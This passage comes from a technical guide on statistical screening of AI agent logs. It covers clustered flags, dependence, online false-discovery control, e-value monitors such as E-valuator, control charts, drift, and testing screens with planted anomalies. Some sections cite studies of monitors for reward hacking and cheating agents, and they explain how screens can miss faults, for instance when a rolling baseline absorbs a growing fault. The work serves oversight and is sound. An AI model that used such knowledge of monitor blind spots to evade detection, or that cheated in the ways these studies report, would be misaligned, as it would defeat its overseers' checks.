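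The operator has to estimate θ, and a simple way is to divide the number of blocks that contain a flag by the total number of flags. With runs as blocks, if 400 flagged steps lie in 25 runs, θ is about 25/400, or 0.06, and the mean cluster has 16 flagged steps. Robert, Segers and Ferro (2008) explain in *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index* that such estimators usually use separate blocks because high scores in different blocks are nearly independent. They also study overlapping blocks. For agent logs, whole runs or tasks are often better blocks than fixed numbers of records.

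Very different patterns of flags can have the same mean cluster size. The mean is ten for 99 single flags and one cluster of 901, and also for 100 clusters of ten. The first pattern calls for one investigation of a large fault and the second for a hundred smaller investigations. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) therefore uses blocks to estimate how often clusters of each size occur.

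The index also assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) cites earlier work on the difficulty of defining the index without that assumption. An estimate from last month's logs may not apply after a new model version changes how often agents retry.

Clusters also make tail fits less precise. In the earlier peaks-over-threshold example, the estimate of the tail shape γ from 200 high scores had a standard error of 0.085. If those scores came in clusters of ten near-copies, they would contain about as much information as 20 independent scores, and the standard error would be about 0.27.

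### Why heavy tails cluster more

Neighbouring records can be correlated without their extreme scores occurring together. Clarke and Hall (2009) explain this in *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence* using a moving average, in which each score is a weighted sum of several nearby random disturbances.

If the disturbances are Gaussian, a single one is very unlikely to be large enough to push a score over a high threshold. A very high score usually requires several moderately large disturbances to coincide. The next score depends on a slightly different set of disturbances, so it is usually back below the threshold. If the disturbances are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from a single enormous disturbance, which pushes every score that includes it over the threshold. For example, one tool call that hangs for six hours will dominate any ten-step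 average that includes it.

An autoregressive series shows the difference in numbers. Each score equals φ times the previous score plus new independent noise, where φ is between −1 and 1. With Gaussian noise the extremal index is 1, whatever the value of φ. If the noise follows Student's t distribution with α degrees of freedom and the screen looks at both tails, Buriticá and colleagues give

θ = 1 − |φ|^α

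With φ = 0.95 and α = 5, θ is 0.23 and the mean cluster contains 4.4 records. With α = 2, which gives a much heavier tail, θ is 0.10 and the mean cluster contains about ten.

For Gaussian series in general, it is enough that the correlation between records h places apart falls faster than 1/log h. This is a weak condition, since 1/log h is still 0.07 for records a million places apart.

Clarke and Hall also found an intermediate case, in which the tail is heavier than exponential but lighter than a power-law tail like that of Student's t. Extremes then cluster only if several disturbances tie for the largest weight in the sum. A plain ten-step average weights all ten disturbances equally, so its extremes arrive in clusters of ten.

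These results describe the limit of a very high threshold, and near-copies can cluster at realistic thresholds even when their scores are Gaussian. Hsing, Hüsler and Reiss (1996), in *The Extremes of a Triangular Array of Normal Random Variables*, showed that clusters persist if the correlation approaches 1 as the log grows, so that (1 − correlation) × log n settles at a finite value. For a million records, log n is 13.8, which suggests that clustering becomes substantial at correlations somewhere above 0.9. Direct calculation at the universal threshold of 5.26 agrees:

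| Correlation between two Gaussian scores | Chance that the second passes if the first does | Mean cluster size in a group of 50 such records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 21% | about 3 |
| 0.99 | 70% | about 17 |
| 1 | 100% | 50 |

Clarke and Hall saw the same pattern in simulations of 500 to 10,000 tests, each repeated 10,000 times. Clustering declined as the tails became lighter, but much more slowly when each score was a sum of ten or fifty equally weighted disturbances, which gives neighbouring scores correlations of 0.9 and 0.98 respectively.

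At high thresholds, an operator can therefore ignore mild correlation between neighbouring Gaussian scores, but not correlation between near-identical records or heavy-tailed scores. The result for Gaussian series also doesn't cover a fault that affects every run on a given night, because the correlation from such a fault does not fade with distance in the log.

### Shared influences and the observed null

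A shared influence can change the whole distribution of scores on a given night. Suppose a slow server causes half of the agents to retry and produce longer runs, while the other half give up early and produce shorter ones. Suppose also that the server's speed accounts for a tenth of the variance in each score. Over many nights, every ordinary score still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each p-value is valid. On any one night, however, the same server speed affects all the scores.

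With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a million ordinary records should produce 100 false alarms. On a night when the server's speed is exactly average, the standard deviation across all records is 0.95, and about 44 pass the threshold. If the server is two standard deviations slower than usual, the standard deviation across records rises to 1.14, and about 290 pass.

Bradley Efron, who proposed the empirical null, found this effect in genetic data. He showed that correlations among genes could considerably widen or narrow the distribution of ordinary scores, according to *Sources of variation in false discovery rate estimation include sample size, correlation, and inherent differences between groups*. In that paper's own simulations, larger blocks of correlated genes made the width vary more between datasets but barely changed its average.

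This is a good reason to fit the null to each night's scores, since a theoretical curve describes only the average night. But in the same simulations, the distribution also widened when more genes really differed between the groups, and this explained most of the widening. An operator therefore can't assume that correlation is the cause of a wide histogram. If a fault has affected a fifth of all runs, refitting the null may treat part of the fault as normal variation.

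It is often better to remove the shared influence before calculating p-values. *FarmTest* (2017) recommends this for data with strong common factors and heavy tails, where standard procedures can control false discoveries inaccurately. In the server example, the operator could compare each run with other runs by the same kind of agent in the same hour. All of these runs used the same slow server, so its effect mostly cancels. Standardising within groups like this hides any fault that the whole group shares, so the operator should also chart the hourly averages.

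### When the Benjamini–Hochberg limit holds

The short proof of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure given earlier needs independent ordinary records. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the same limit of q × n₀/n holds under a weaker condition, positive regression dependence on the ordinary records. Let X be the list of all scores, and let D be any set of such lists with the property that raising a score never takes a list out of the set. "At least 20 records score above 4" is one such set. The condition is that for every ordinary record i,

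P(X is in D | score of record i = x) never decreases as x increases

In other words, a higher score on one ordinary record never makes high scores on other records less likely. For Gaussian scores and a screen that flags only high ones, this condition holds if no ordinary record's score is negatively correlated with any other record's score. Correlations among the anomalous records don't matter.

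Much of the dependence in agent logs is probably of this positive kind, because a shared defect or outage tends to raise scores together. The server that lengthens half the runs and shortens the rest, however, creates negative correlations between the two halves. A fixed computing allowance also creates negative correlations if a long run leaves less for the others, as does standardising within groups. For example, subtracting the mean of ten independent scores from each score gives every pair a correlation of −1/9. Slight negative correlation is unlikely to do much harm. Benjamini and Yekutieli mention the case of two Gaussian scores with negative correlation and no real effects, where the chance of a false alarm exceeds its limit very slightly.

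The limit still applies only to the average false share across screens. In the running example, 100 of a million transcripts are bad. If the ordinary ones come in groups of 50 identical copies, the procedure with a 10% limit raises no false alarms in about 77% of screens. In the other 23%, it flags at least one whole group, which makes about 39% of the list false, or more if it flags several groups. The false share averages about 10%, but no single screen comes near that figure. Rayaprolu and Chi (2014), in *False Discovery Variance Reduction in Large Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Tests*, likewise warn that ignoring dependence often makes the false share vary unacceptably widely, even when its average is acceptable.

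For dependence of any other kind, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure keeps its limit if the operator first divides q by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For a million records this sum is about 14.4, so an operator who wants a 10% limit has to run the procedure at 0.69%. In the running example with independent records, the threshold rises from 4.30 to 4.95, and the screen catches about 52 of the 100 bad transcripts, down from 76 but still more than the 37 that Bonferroni's rule catches.

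The correction is usually too cautious. When there are no real effects, the uncorrected procedure can exceed its limit by the full factor, but Benjamini and Yekutieli call the joint distribution that achieves this "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". When the dependence is positive, the correction makes bursts rarer by raising the threshold, but does nothing else about them. It makes most sense when an operator needs a proven limit and cannot rule out negative dependence. Otherwise, accounting for the groups directly usually loses less power.

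### Screening groups of records

The operator first decides which records belong together. Runs can be grouped by a shared task identifier, prompt version, server or hour, and embeddings can identify near-copies that have no label in common. The operator should define the groups before looking at the flags, because groups chosen to fit the flags will make coincidences look like patterns.

One approach is to give each group a single score, such as the average of its records. This can reveal faults that are too weak to see in individual runs. Suppose that a defective task raises the scores of all 50 of its runs by 1 standard deviation. If the ordinary variation between the runs were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14, and the fault would shift it by about 7 standard deviations. With a correlation of ρ between m runs of one task, the variance of the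 average is

(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

A correlation of just 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 0.34 and reduces the shift to 2.9. The 50 runs then provide as much information as about 8.5 independent runs.

If the operator assumed independence and screened 20,000 ordinary groups at the Bonferroni threshold of 4.56, a correlation of 0.1 between records in the same group would produce about 600 false alarms instead of the expected 0.05. Comparing the group's average with the averages of logged groups of the same size is safer, because those groups contain the same kind of correlation. Each logged group then provides one reference score, so a million logged runs in groups of 50 provide only 20,000 scores.

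Another option is to compare the highest score in each group, which works better when only one run in 50 is bad. Larger groups are more likely to contain a high score, so this comparison also needs groups of the same size.

A simpler approach is to keep one record per group and discard the rest. The choice must not depend on the score, so the operator can take the first record or a random one. This loses very little when the records are nearly identical, but it can miss most bad runs when repeated runs differ. If one run in a group of 50 is bad, a random choice will miss it 98% of the time. A compromise is to use one record per group when building the reference set and still screen every new record. The reference scores are then closer to independent, but if group sizes differ, the operator has to weight those scores so that the reference set has the same mix of tasks as the new log.

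To plan the reviewers' workload, the operator also needs to know how widely the number of false alarms varies. Resampling whole blocks gives an estimate:

1. Divide a log of ordinary records into groups, or into long stretches of consecutive steps if the records form one series.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many groups as the log.
3. Apply the threshold and count the flags.
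4. Repeat this a few thousand times and look at the spread of the counts.

Suppose a log of 1,000 tasks with ten runs each has 30 false alarms. Resampling whole tasks gives false-alarm counts with a standard deviation of about 5.5 if the alarms are in 30 different tasks, and about 17 if they are in all ten runs of three tasks. Resampling individual records would give about 5.5 in both cases. With only three affected tasks, even the estimate of 17 is rough, and resampling can't account for an outage unlike any in the log.

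Counting flags per task needs no model of the correlation and can save reviewers a lot of time. A list of 200 flags from six tasks may require only six investigations, so a reviewer can start with two or three flagged runs from each task. The counts can also show that a task's flags are related. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a task with 50 independent ordinary runs produces 0.05 false alarms on average. Among 20,000 such tasks, the expected number with four or more is about 0.005. If one task has four flags, its runs almost certainly have something in common, though it may be a harmless feature of the task. The four hacks that the Accio Team found would have stood out in such a count.

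The operator should count flags by more than one label. In the OpenAI test, agents with many different tasks used the same message board, so a count by task could have left only a few of their flags under each task. Their shared package repository and overlapping run times would have been better labels.

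## Screening logs that keep arriving

Agents in live use add to their logs every day, so an operator has to screen again and again, and small chances of error add up. Suppose a team limits the family-wise error rate to 5% for each week's transcripts, because any flag shuts an agent down. If the weeks are independent and each screen uses its full 5%, the chance of at least one false shutdown in a year is

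1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

Every weekly screen has kept its guarantee, but the guarantee only covers one week.

### Spending an error budget over time

The simplest remedy is to set a limit for the whole year and divide it among the weeks. A yearly limit of 5% leaves 0.096% for each of 52 weeks, and by the union bound this works even if the weeks are dependent. With a million transcripts a week, the threshold rises from 5.33 standard deviations to 6.00. In the running example, where a fault raises the scores of 100 transcripts by 5 standard deviations, the weekly screen then catches about 16 of them instead of 37.

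If the screening has no end date, the operator can choose weekly limits that shrink fast enough for their total never to exceed 5%. Statisticians call this alpha-spending. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, give the example of halving the limit each time. The first week gets 2.5% and the second 1.25%, but the twentieth gets only about 1 in 21 million for its entire screen. They point out that later discoveries become very unlikely. Limits that shrink more slowly only delay this problem. It is usually more sensible to renew the 5% every year and state that it is a yearly figure. Over ten independent years, this allows up to a 40% chance of a false shutdown.

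### Earning the budget back

A limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) is easier to sustain, because each real anomaly flagged allows more false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but online methods decide on each record as it arrives, using only the earlier decisions.

Foster and Stine proposed the first such method in 2008. The operator starts with a small budget, called alpha-wealth, pays some of it to test each record, and earns more whenever the screen flags one. LORD, which Javanmard and Montanari developed, fixes in advance how the operator spends each amount. It uses a sequence γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … that never increases and sums to 1. In an improved version called LORD++, the level for record t is

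α_t = w₀γ_t + (α − w₀)γ_(t − first flag) + α × (sum of γ_(t − flag) over all later flags)

Here α is the FDR limit, w₀ is the starting budget, and "flag" stands for the position of an earlier flagged record. The screen flags record t if its p-value is at most α_t. Each flag adds a series of amounts to the thresholds for later records, and these amounts are largest just after the flag.

Take α = 10%, w₀ = 5% and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Eight records arrive with these p-values:

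| Record | p-value | Level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.0250 | pass |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | flag |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.0292 | pass |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.0108 | flag |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0558 | flag |
| 6 | 0.620 | 0.0704 | pass |
| 7 | 0.030 | 0.0276 | pass |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.0152 | pass |

The level for the fifth record is 0.0558, the sum of 0.05/30 from the starting budget, 0.05/12 from the first flag and 0.10/2 from the second. The screen flags that record, which has a p-value of 0.040, but not the seventh, which has a p-value of 0.030, because by then most of the budget added by recent flags has been used. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would have flagged both.

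The reasoning behind the guarantee resembles that for Benjamini–Hochberg. The expected number of false alarms is at most the sum of the levels, and LORD++ keeps that sum, divided by the number of flags, at or below α. After eight records the sum is 0.242 and there are three flags, so the estimated share of flags that are false is 8.1%. The first flag adds less to later levels than subsequent flags do, because the divisor is 1 with either zero flags or one.

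*SAFFRON* (2018) describes SAFFRON as an adaptive version of LORD. Testing a record with a p-value below a cut-off, usually 0.5, uses none of the error budget, but at that cut-off each flagged record also adds only half as much to the budget. When nearly all records are ordinary, about half fall below the cut-off and the two changes cancel out. When many are anomalous, most of those fall below it, which leaves more of the budget for other tests. In simulations in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022), SAFFRON found more real effects than LORD++ once these made up over 5% of the tests.

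The proofs that both methods control the FDR assume that ordinary p-values are independent of one another and of the anomalous ones, and that an extra flag in the past never lowers a later level. Under the weaker condition that each ordinary p-value remains valid given the earlier decisions, the methods still limit the ratio of expected false alarms to expected flags. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the FDR guarantee to positive dependence between nearby records, which suits bursts of similar runs better. Agent runs also overlap in time, and Robertson and colleagues describe versions for overlapping tests, which set each level when a test starts and tend to be more cautious.

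### Long stretches without anomalies

Online methods work best when discoveries are common. Robertson and colleagues applied them to 172,328 p-values from a database on the effects of disabling mouse genes. Alpha-spending found 795 effects, LORD++ 8,517 and SAFFRON 14,268, compared with 12,907 for Benjamini–Hochberg. Agent logs may contain only one bad transcript in 10,000, so an online method could run for a long time without a discovery, and it gains no further allowance for false alarms until it makes one.

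The next table shows the LORD++ level after a run of records with no flags. It uses α = 10%, w₀ = 5% and the default sequence that Robertson and colleagues recommend, which falls much more slowly than the one in the example above. The last column shows the chance of flagging a record shifted by 5 standard deviations.

| Records since the start, none flagged | Level | Chance of catching the next bad record |
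|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 47,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6 million | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 750 million | 17% |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 4% |

A service with a million transcripts a day would reach the last row in 100 days. Statisticians call this alpha-death. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, consider it the biggest practical problem with using online FDR methods for anomaly detection. In their simulations, LORD, SAFFRON and a related method called ADDIS did about equally badly when anomalies were rare.

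The opposite problem, piggybacking, occurs after a burst of flags. As with Benjamini–Hochberg, an outage that produces 1,000 flags at a 10% limit allows about 100 false alarms, but here they can fall among the records that arrive afterward. The FDR over the whole history stays within its limit even when most of the new flags are false.

*Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) introduced a remedy for both problems, which is to give old flags less weight. Each flag's weight shrinks by a factor δ with every new record. In the original proposal, the screen paused when its levels became too low. Rebjock and colleagues object that a paused screen would miss even the most extreme record, and that nobody had proved that the limit survives a restart. They showed that the levels can instead have a floor. Their condition permits a constant level of

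α × η × (1 − δ)

even if the screen never flags anything, where η is a small number added to the count of flags. With α = 10%, η = 1 and a memory of about a million records (δ = 0.999999), the floor is 1 in 10 million. The screen would then always catch at least 42% of bad records with a shift of 5. The price is about one false alarm every ten days on a stream of a million ordinary transcripts a day, and the guarantee covers only the recent past.

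Many teams don't need an immediate decision on each record. If people read the flags each morning, the operator can collect the night's records and use one of the batch versions of LORD or SAFFRON that Robertson and colleagues describe. The batch version of LORD is the same as LORD++ when each batch holds one record, and the same as Benjamini–Hochberg when all the records are in one batch. The batch versions detect more anomalies when the batches are larger, and the FDR limit also holds within each batch.

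### Repeated looks at one transcript

A monitor that checks an agent as it works retests the same transcript after every step. Suppose the step scores in an ordinary run are independent and Gaussian, and the monitor applies a two-sided 5% test to their running average after each step. It will flag 19% of ordinary runs within 10 steps and 37% within 100, and a false alarm would be certain if the run went on forever.

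Operators can use e-values to keep checking as new records arrive. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 for an ordinary record. One can think of it as the payout from a 1-unit bet that the run has gone wrong, at odds that give no expected profit if it hasn't.

Suppose a tool call fails 10% of the time in ordinary runs, regardless of earlier calls, and 30% of the time in runs that have gone wrong. The operator multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after each failed call and by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 after each successful one. In an ordinary run, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so the expected value of the evidence after the next call always equals its current value. A sequence of products with this property is called a test martingale. In a bad run, the evidence reaches 100 after roughly 30 calls.

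The operator can flag the run as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α, however often the program checks. Ville's inequality guarantees that

P(the evidence in an ordinary run ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes it as a sequential extension of Markov's inequality, and the proof is short:

1. Start with evidence of 1, and stop multiplying the first time it reaches 1/α.
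2. Each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 given everything so far, so the expected final evidence is at most 1, whenever the multiplying stops.
3. The final evidence is at least 1/α in every run that reached the threshold and never negative in the others. The expected value is therefore at least P(reaching 1/α) × 1/α.
4. Since this can't be more than 1, the probability is at most α.

With α = 1%, the threshold is 100. Five failed calls at the start of a run bring the evidence to 3^5 = 243 and raise an alarm. After 20 successful calls, however, the evidence is down to 0.0066, and it would take nine failures in a row to reach 100. Such a monitor can be slow to detect an agent that goes wrong late in a long run.

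The guarantee holds even when steps depend on each other, as long as the expected multiplier, given the past, stays at or below 1. An agent that retries a broken test violates that condition, because one failure makes the next more likely even in an ordinary run. The operator would need failure rates that account for the previous calls.

Operators can also use e-values to limit the FDR to q among n transcripts. They find the largest k for which at least k transcripts have e-values of at least n/(kq), then flag the k transcripts with the largest e-values. This method, called e-BH, is valid under any dependence between transcripts, but it requires a lot of evidence. With a million transcripts, q = 10% and 100 flags, each flagged transcript needs an e-value of at least 100,000.

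### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, first released in December 2025, applied these ideas to AI agents. Their program watches for runs that will end in a wrong answer, so an "ordinary" run here is one that will succeed. It needs a set of finished runs with known outcomes, and works as follows:

1. A verifier scores the run after every step. For two tool-using agents, the verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the probability of success.
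2. On one part of the finished runs, a simple classifier for each step learns to predict success from all the scores so far.
3. The program turns the classifier's estimate g into a ratio that says how much more likely these scores are in a failing run than in a successful one:

   M = ((1 − g)/g) × (share of runs that succeed / share that fail)

4. For each successful run in the other part, the program records the highest M it ever reached. It sets the threshold near the top of these maxima.
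5. It flags a new run the first time M exceeds the threshold.

If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. If these probabilities were exact, M would be a test martingale, and no other e-process's logarithm would grow faster on average in failing runs. The operator could then use 1/α as the threshold without any reference runs. But M is only an estimate, so Ville's inequality may not hold. The maxima avoid this problem because they show how high M actually rose in successful runs, whatever its errors.

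The threshold comes with two settings. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of reference runs, the false alarm rate is at most α. This requires at least

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

successful reference runs. The reason is that all n maxima fall below the level the threshold should have with probability up to (1 − α)^n, and this must not exceed δ. As with a threshold set at the highest reference score, n is 59 for α = δ = 5% and about 30,000 for α = 1 in 10,000. With fewer runs, the program sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

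Averaged over all reference sets, the false alarm rate is at most α + δ. Sadhuka and colleagues set α to nine tenths of their overall limit and δ to one tenth. An operator who did the same would need 116 successful runs for an overall limit of 5%, and about 128,000 for a limit of 0.01%.

They tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions. These are the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false alarm limit of 40%:

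| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from reference maxima | 12% | 36% |
| Ratio M, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score taken at face value | 60% | 84% |

E-valuator stayed within the limit on every dataset. A limit of 40% makes sense for its purpose of stopping failing runs early to cut computing costs, but not for finding rare misconduct.

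A later comparison suggests that the ratio isn't always worth computing. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets a single threshold on the verifier's own score, using the worst score of each reference run. On mathematics problems, the version of this method with a high-probability guarantee caught about as many failures as E-valuator and raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through the solution. On red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, E-valuator caught more. With the threshold of 1/α, E-valuator exceeded false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by the small model Mistral-7B, which supports using reference maxima.

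The two studies may disagree because they used different verifiers. If the latest score already sums up the whole run, the earlier scores add little. In any case, the verifier mattered more than the statistics. At a limit of 30%, Schirmer and colleagues caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when the verifier was a model trained to check mathematics, but only about half when it was Mistral's own confidence in its words.

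### Control charts

Because a production line may run for decades, factories usually limit how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever raising one. The average run length of a control chart is the average number of measurements until a false alarm when nothing has changed. (Sadhuka and colleagues use the same term for the number of steps until they catch a failing run.) If measurements are independent and each has a false-positive rate p, the average run length is 1/p. For the one-sided rule of three standard deviations, it is 1/0.00135, or about 741.

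Even a chart with an average run length of 1,000 nights between false alarms has a 31% chance of raising one in its first year. But unlike alpha-spending, the chart does not lose sensitivity over time.

An operator can use a chart to follow a nightly summary of the log, such as the average score. A common choice is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses:

S_tonight = max(0, S_last night + z − k)

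Here z is tonight's average in standard deviations from its usual value, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, false alarms occur about once every 930 nights on average. If the nightly average rises by one standard deviation, the chart raises an alarm after about 10 nights on average, compared with about 52 for a chart that tests each night separately and has the same false alarm rate. The standard deviation must be calculated from the variation between past nights, because the transcripts within a night are not independent.

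One can also build a control chart from e-values. Ville's inequality covers evidence that accumulates from one fixed starting point, but a fault may begin at any time. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which monitors deployed prediction models, defines a separate product of e-values for each possible starting time. The sum of all these products is easy to update:

R_now = (1 + R_before) × latest e-value

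While nothing has changed, the expected value of R rises by at most 1 with each record. The average run length, which is the average number of records R takes to reach a limit A, is therefore at least A.

### When ordinary behaviour changes

All these methods need correct p-values or e-values, and a change in the agents can suddenly make both wrong. A new model version may check its work more often, a new tool may add steps, and new users may bring longer tasks. If an upgrade raises ordinary scores by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for 100 false alarms per million transcripts will produce about 640.

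Small errors in the p-values do little harm. Robertson and colleagues note that if an ordinary record's p-value is at most 20% more likely than it should be to fall below any given level, the online methods keep the FDR within 1.2 times its limit. In the upgrade example, however, the chance of falling below the threshold is more than six times what it should be.

The bulk of the scores is a better guide to drift than the number of flags, because rare anomalies barely affect it, while a rise in flags may also mean more bad transcripts. In an unchanged log, half of the new records score above the old median. A shift of only 0.1 standard deviations raises that share to 54%. The operator can start the evidence for a change at 1, then multiply it by 1.08 for each record above the old median and by 0.92 for each one below. With that shift, the evidence reaches 1,000 after about 2,200 records, which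 takes about three minutes in a log that receives a million records a day.

This calculation assumes independent records. If 50 near-copies of one run arrive together and all score above the median, they multiply the evidence by 47, and two such groups are enough to cause a false alarm. Counting each group once, or using hourly averages, avoids most of this problem.

With so much data, almost any change becomes statistically significant, so the operator has to decide how large a change matters. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises false alarms from 100 to about 150 per million, which a team might accept. Counting the records above the old 99.9th percentile also helps, because the tail can grow while the median stays the same, as happened with Claude Code's longest working periods.

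### When to recalibrate

Operators know about some changes in advance, such as the release of a new model version. They should start a new reference set as soon as the version comes out instead of waiting for a chart to raise an alarm. A gradual release helps them build this set. If 1% of a million daily runs use the new version at first, the operator collects 10,000 reference runs a day and has 100,000 after ten days, enough for a fairly stable false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Until then, reviewers can read a fixed number of the new version's highest-scoring runs. Test runs before the release give a first idea of the new scores, but test tasks rarely match what users ask for.

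If the mix of tasks has changed but the agents handle each task as before, reweighting the old reference set may be enough. Unexplained drift needs investigating first, because recalibrating straight away would treat its cause as normal. Reading a few dozen records from the part of the distribution that shifted will often show whether a software update or a fault caused it.

Many operators would rather automate this with a rolling baseline, such as the last four weeks of logs. The baseline adapts to gradual changes without anyone having to make decisions, but it also adapts to gradual faults. Suppose a fault makes transcripts score higher than any ordinary transcript, and the number of affected transcripts doubles every week. The screen flags records that score higher than all but 1 in 10,000 records in the reference set.

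| Bad transcripts per million this week | Caught with a fixed clean reference set | Caught with a rolling four-week reference set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 427 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 427 |
| 64,000 | 64,000 | 427 |

With the rolling set, the number of bad transcripts caught never rises, because they build up in the reference set as fast as in the new log. A fault that grows more slowly is even harder to see. If it grows by 10% a week, the screen flags about 126 transcripts per million, hardly more than the 100 false alarms the operator expects.

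The operator can prevent much of this by reading the flagged transcripts and keeping the bad ones out of the reference set from the beginning, while the screen still catches all of them. This fails if reviewers fall behind or the early cases score too low to be flagged, so it is safer to also keep an older, carefully reviewed reference set and compare each new baseline with it before use. If the new threshold is higher than the old one, the records that score between the two are worth reading, because only the old threshold would flag them. Reading a small random sample every week is another check and would probably reveal the fault in the table by the time it affected 64,000 transcripts in a million.

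## Testing a screen, and what working screens report

A screen can exceed its stated false-alarm limit if the tail is heavier, the reference logs are older or the records are more alike than its operator assumed. The operator can check this by counting false alarms on logs that were not used to set the threshold. Finding out what the screen misses takes more work, because the operator has to plant known anomalies in the logs and read a sample of the unflagged records.

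### Counting false alarms on new logs

Suppose the operator believes that the false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000. To test this, the operator runs the screen on a million newer records and reads everything it flags. The operator does not need to read the other records, because nearly all of them are ordinary, so dividing the number of false alarms by a million gives a close estimate of the false-positive rate. If the operator is right and the records are independent, there should be about 100 false alarms, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 130 would put the true rate between 109 and 154 per million with 95% confidence, so the threshold would be too low.

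A small test can miss an error of this kind. With 10,000 records, a screen running at the intended rate would raise one false alarm on average, and a screen running at three times that rate would still raise one or none in 20% of tests. Related records also weaken the test, for instance if 100 of the 130 false alarms came from one broken task.

The measured false-positive rate is worth publishing alongside the intended one. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used language models to rate transcripts from 0 to 10, set each model's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on held-out data, and reported the rate measured at that threshold. The two rates can differ even without drift, because tied ratings on an 11-point scale rarely allow a rate of exactly 5%.

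### Planting known anomalies

Real anomalies are often too rare for an operator to measure how many a screen catches, so the operator may have to create some. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* found few clear faults in its development logs, so it altered tasks and prompts to produce known faults. It used the resulting transcripts while writing its scanners, which are language models, each instructed to look for one kind of fault. The final test used only unaltered transcripts.

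Planted anomalies may be easier to catch than natural ones, or just different from them. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites earlier work in which monitors that learned from agents told to cheat often failed to recognise cheating that arose by itself during training. The variety of planted anomalies matters as much as their number. If a screen catches 90 of 100 independent planted anomalies, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 83% to 94%. But if all 100 are copies of one trick, the operator has learned only that the screen usually catches that trick.

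The operator should measure the catch rate at the threshold that the live screen uses, because detectors with nearly the same AUC, a measure of overall ranking quality, can differ greatly at strict thresholds. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detecting cheating while a model writes code, reports results for two versions of its detector with AUCs of 0.973 and 0.974. With thresholds set at 1%, the first caught 84% of the cheating and the second 76%. At 0.1%, the first caught 67% and the second 17%.

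Planting anomalies in a live log can also change the result, because the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold becomes less strict as the number of clear anomalies grows. If the operator adds 1,000 bad transcripts to the running example, the procedure catches about 90% of them instead of the usual 76%, which makes the screen look better than it is on a normal night. The operator can avoid this by adding only a handful at a time or by applying the previous night's threshold to the planted transcripts.

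### Reading the records that the screen passed

Planted anomalies cover only the faults that somebody thought of planting. A random sample of unflagged records can reveal others, but a clean sample proves less than one might expect. If a reviewer reads 3,000 unflagged records and finds nothing wrong, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad ones is

1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.1%

In a million records, that still allows about 1,000 bad ones.

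Suppose the log has 100 bad transcripts per million and the screen catches none of them. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts would contain 0.3 bad ones on average and none 74% of the time, so a reviewer would usually find nothing wrong even though the screen was useless. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 10 bad transcripts per million remain, someone would have to read a random sample of about 300,000 without finding any. Reading even 3,000 would take one person most of a year, because an average benchmark run takes about 35 minutes to read with the repeated text removed.

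Reviewers also miss faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* assumes that people notice 80% of faults and scanners 50%, which raises the number of clean transcripts needed to rule out a 5% fault rate from 59 to about 75 for people and 120 for scanners. If people notice 80% of faults, the clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to 1,250 bad records in a million instead of 1,000.

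The operator can find misses much faster by reading records just below the threshold than by reading a random sample. In the running example with a fixed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 3.72 and the screen misses about 10 of the 100 bad transcripts. About nine of those 10 score between 2.72 and 3.72, together with about 3,160 ordinary transcripts. Reading that band takes about as long as reading a random sample of 3,000, which would contain an average of 0.03 missed transcripts.

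This works only for faults that raise the score. A fault that doesn't, such as the flight booked with the wrong credit card, could be anywhere in the ranking. A sensible plan is to spend most of the reading time near the threshold and the rest on a random sample of the records below it.

### Weighting the sample back to the log

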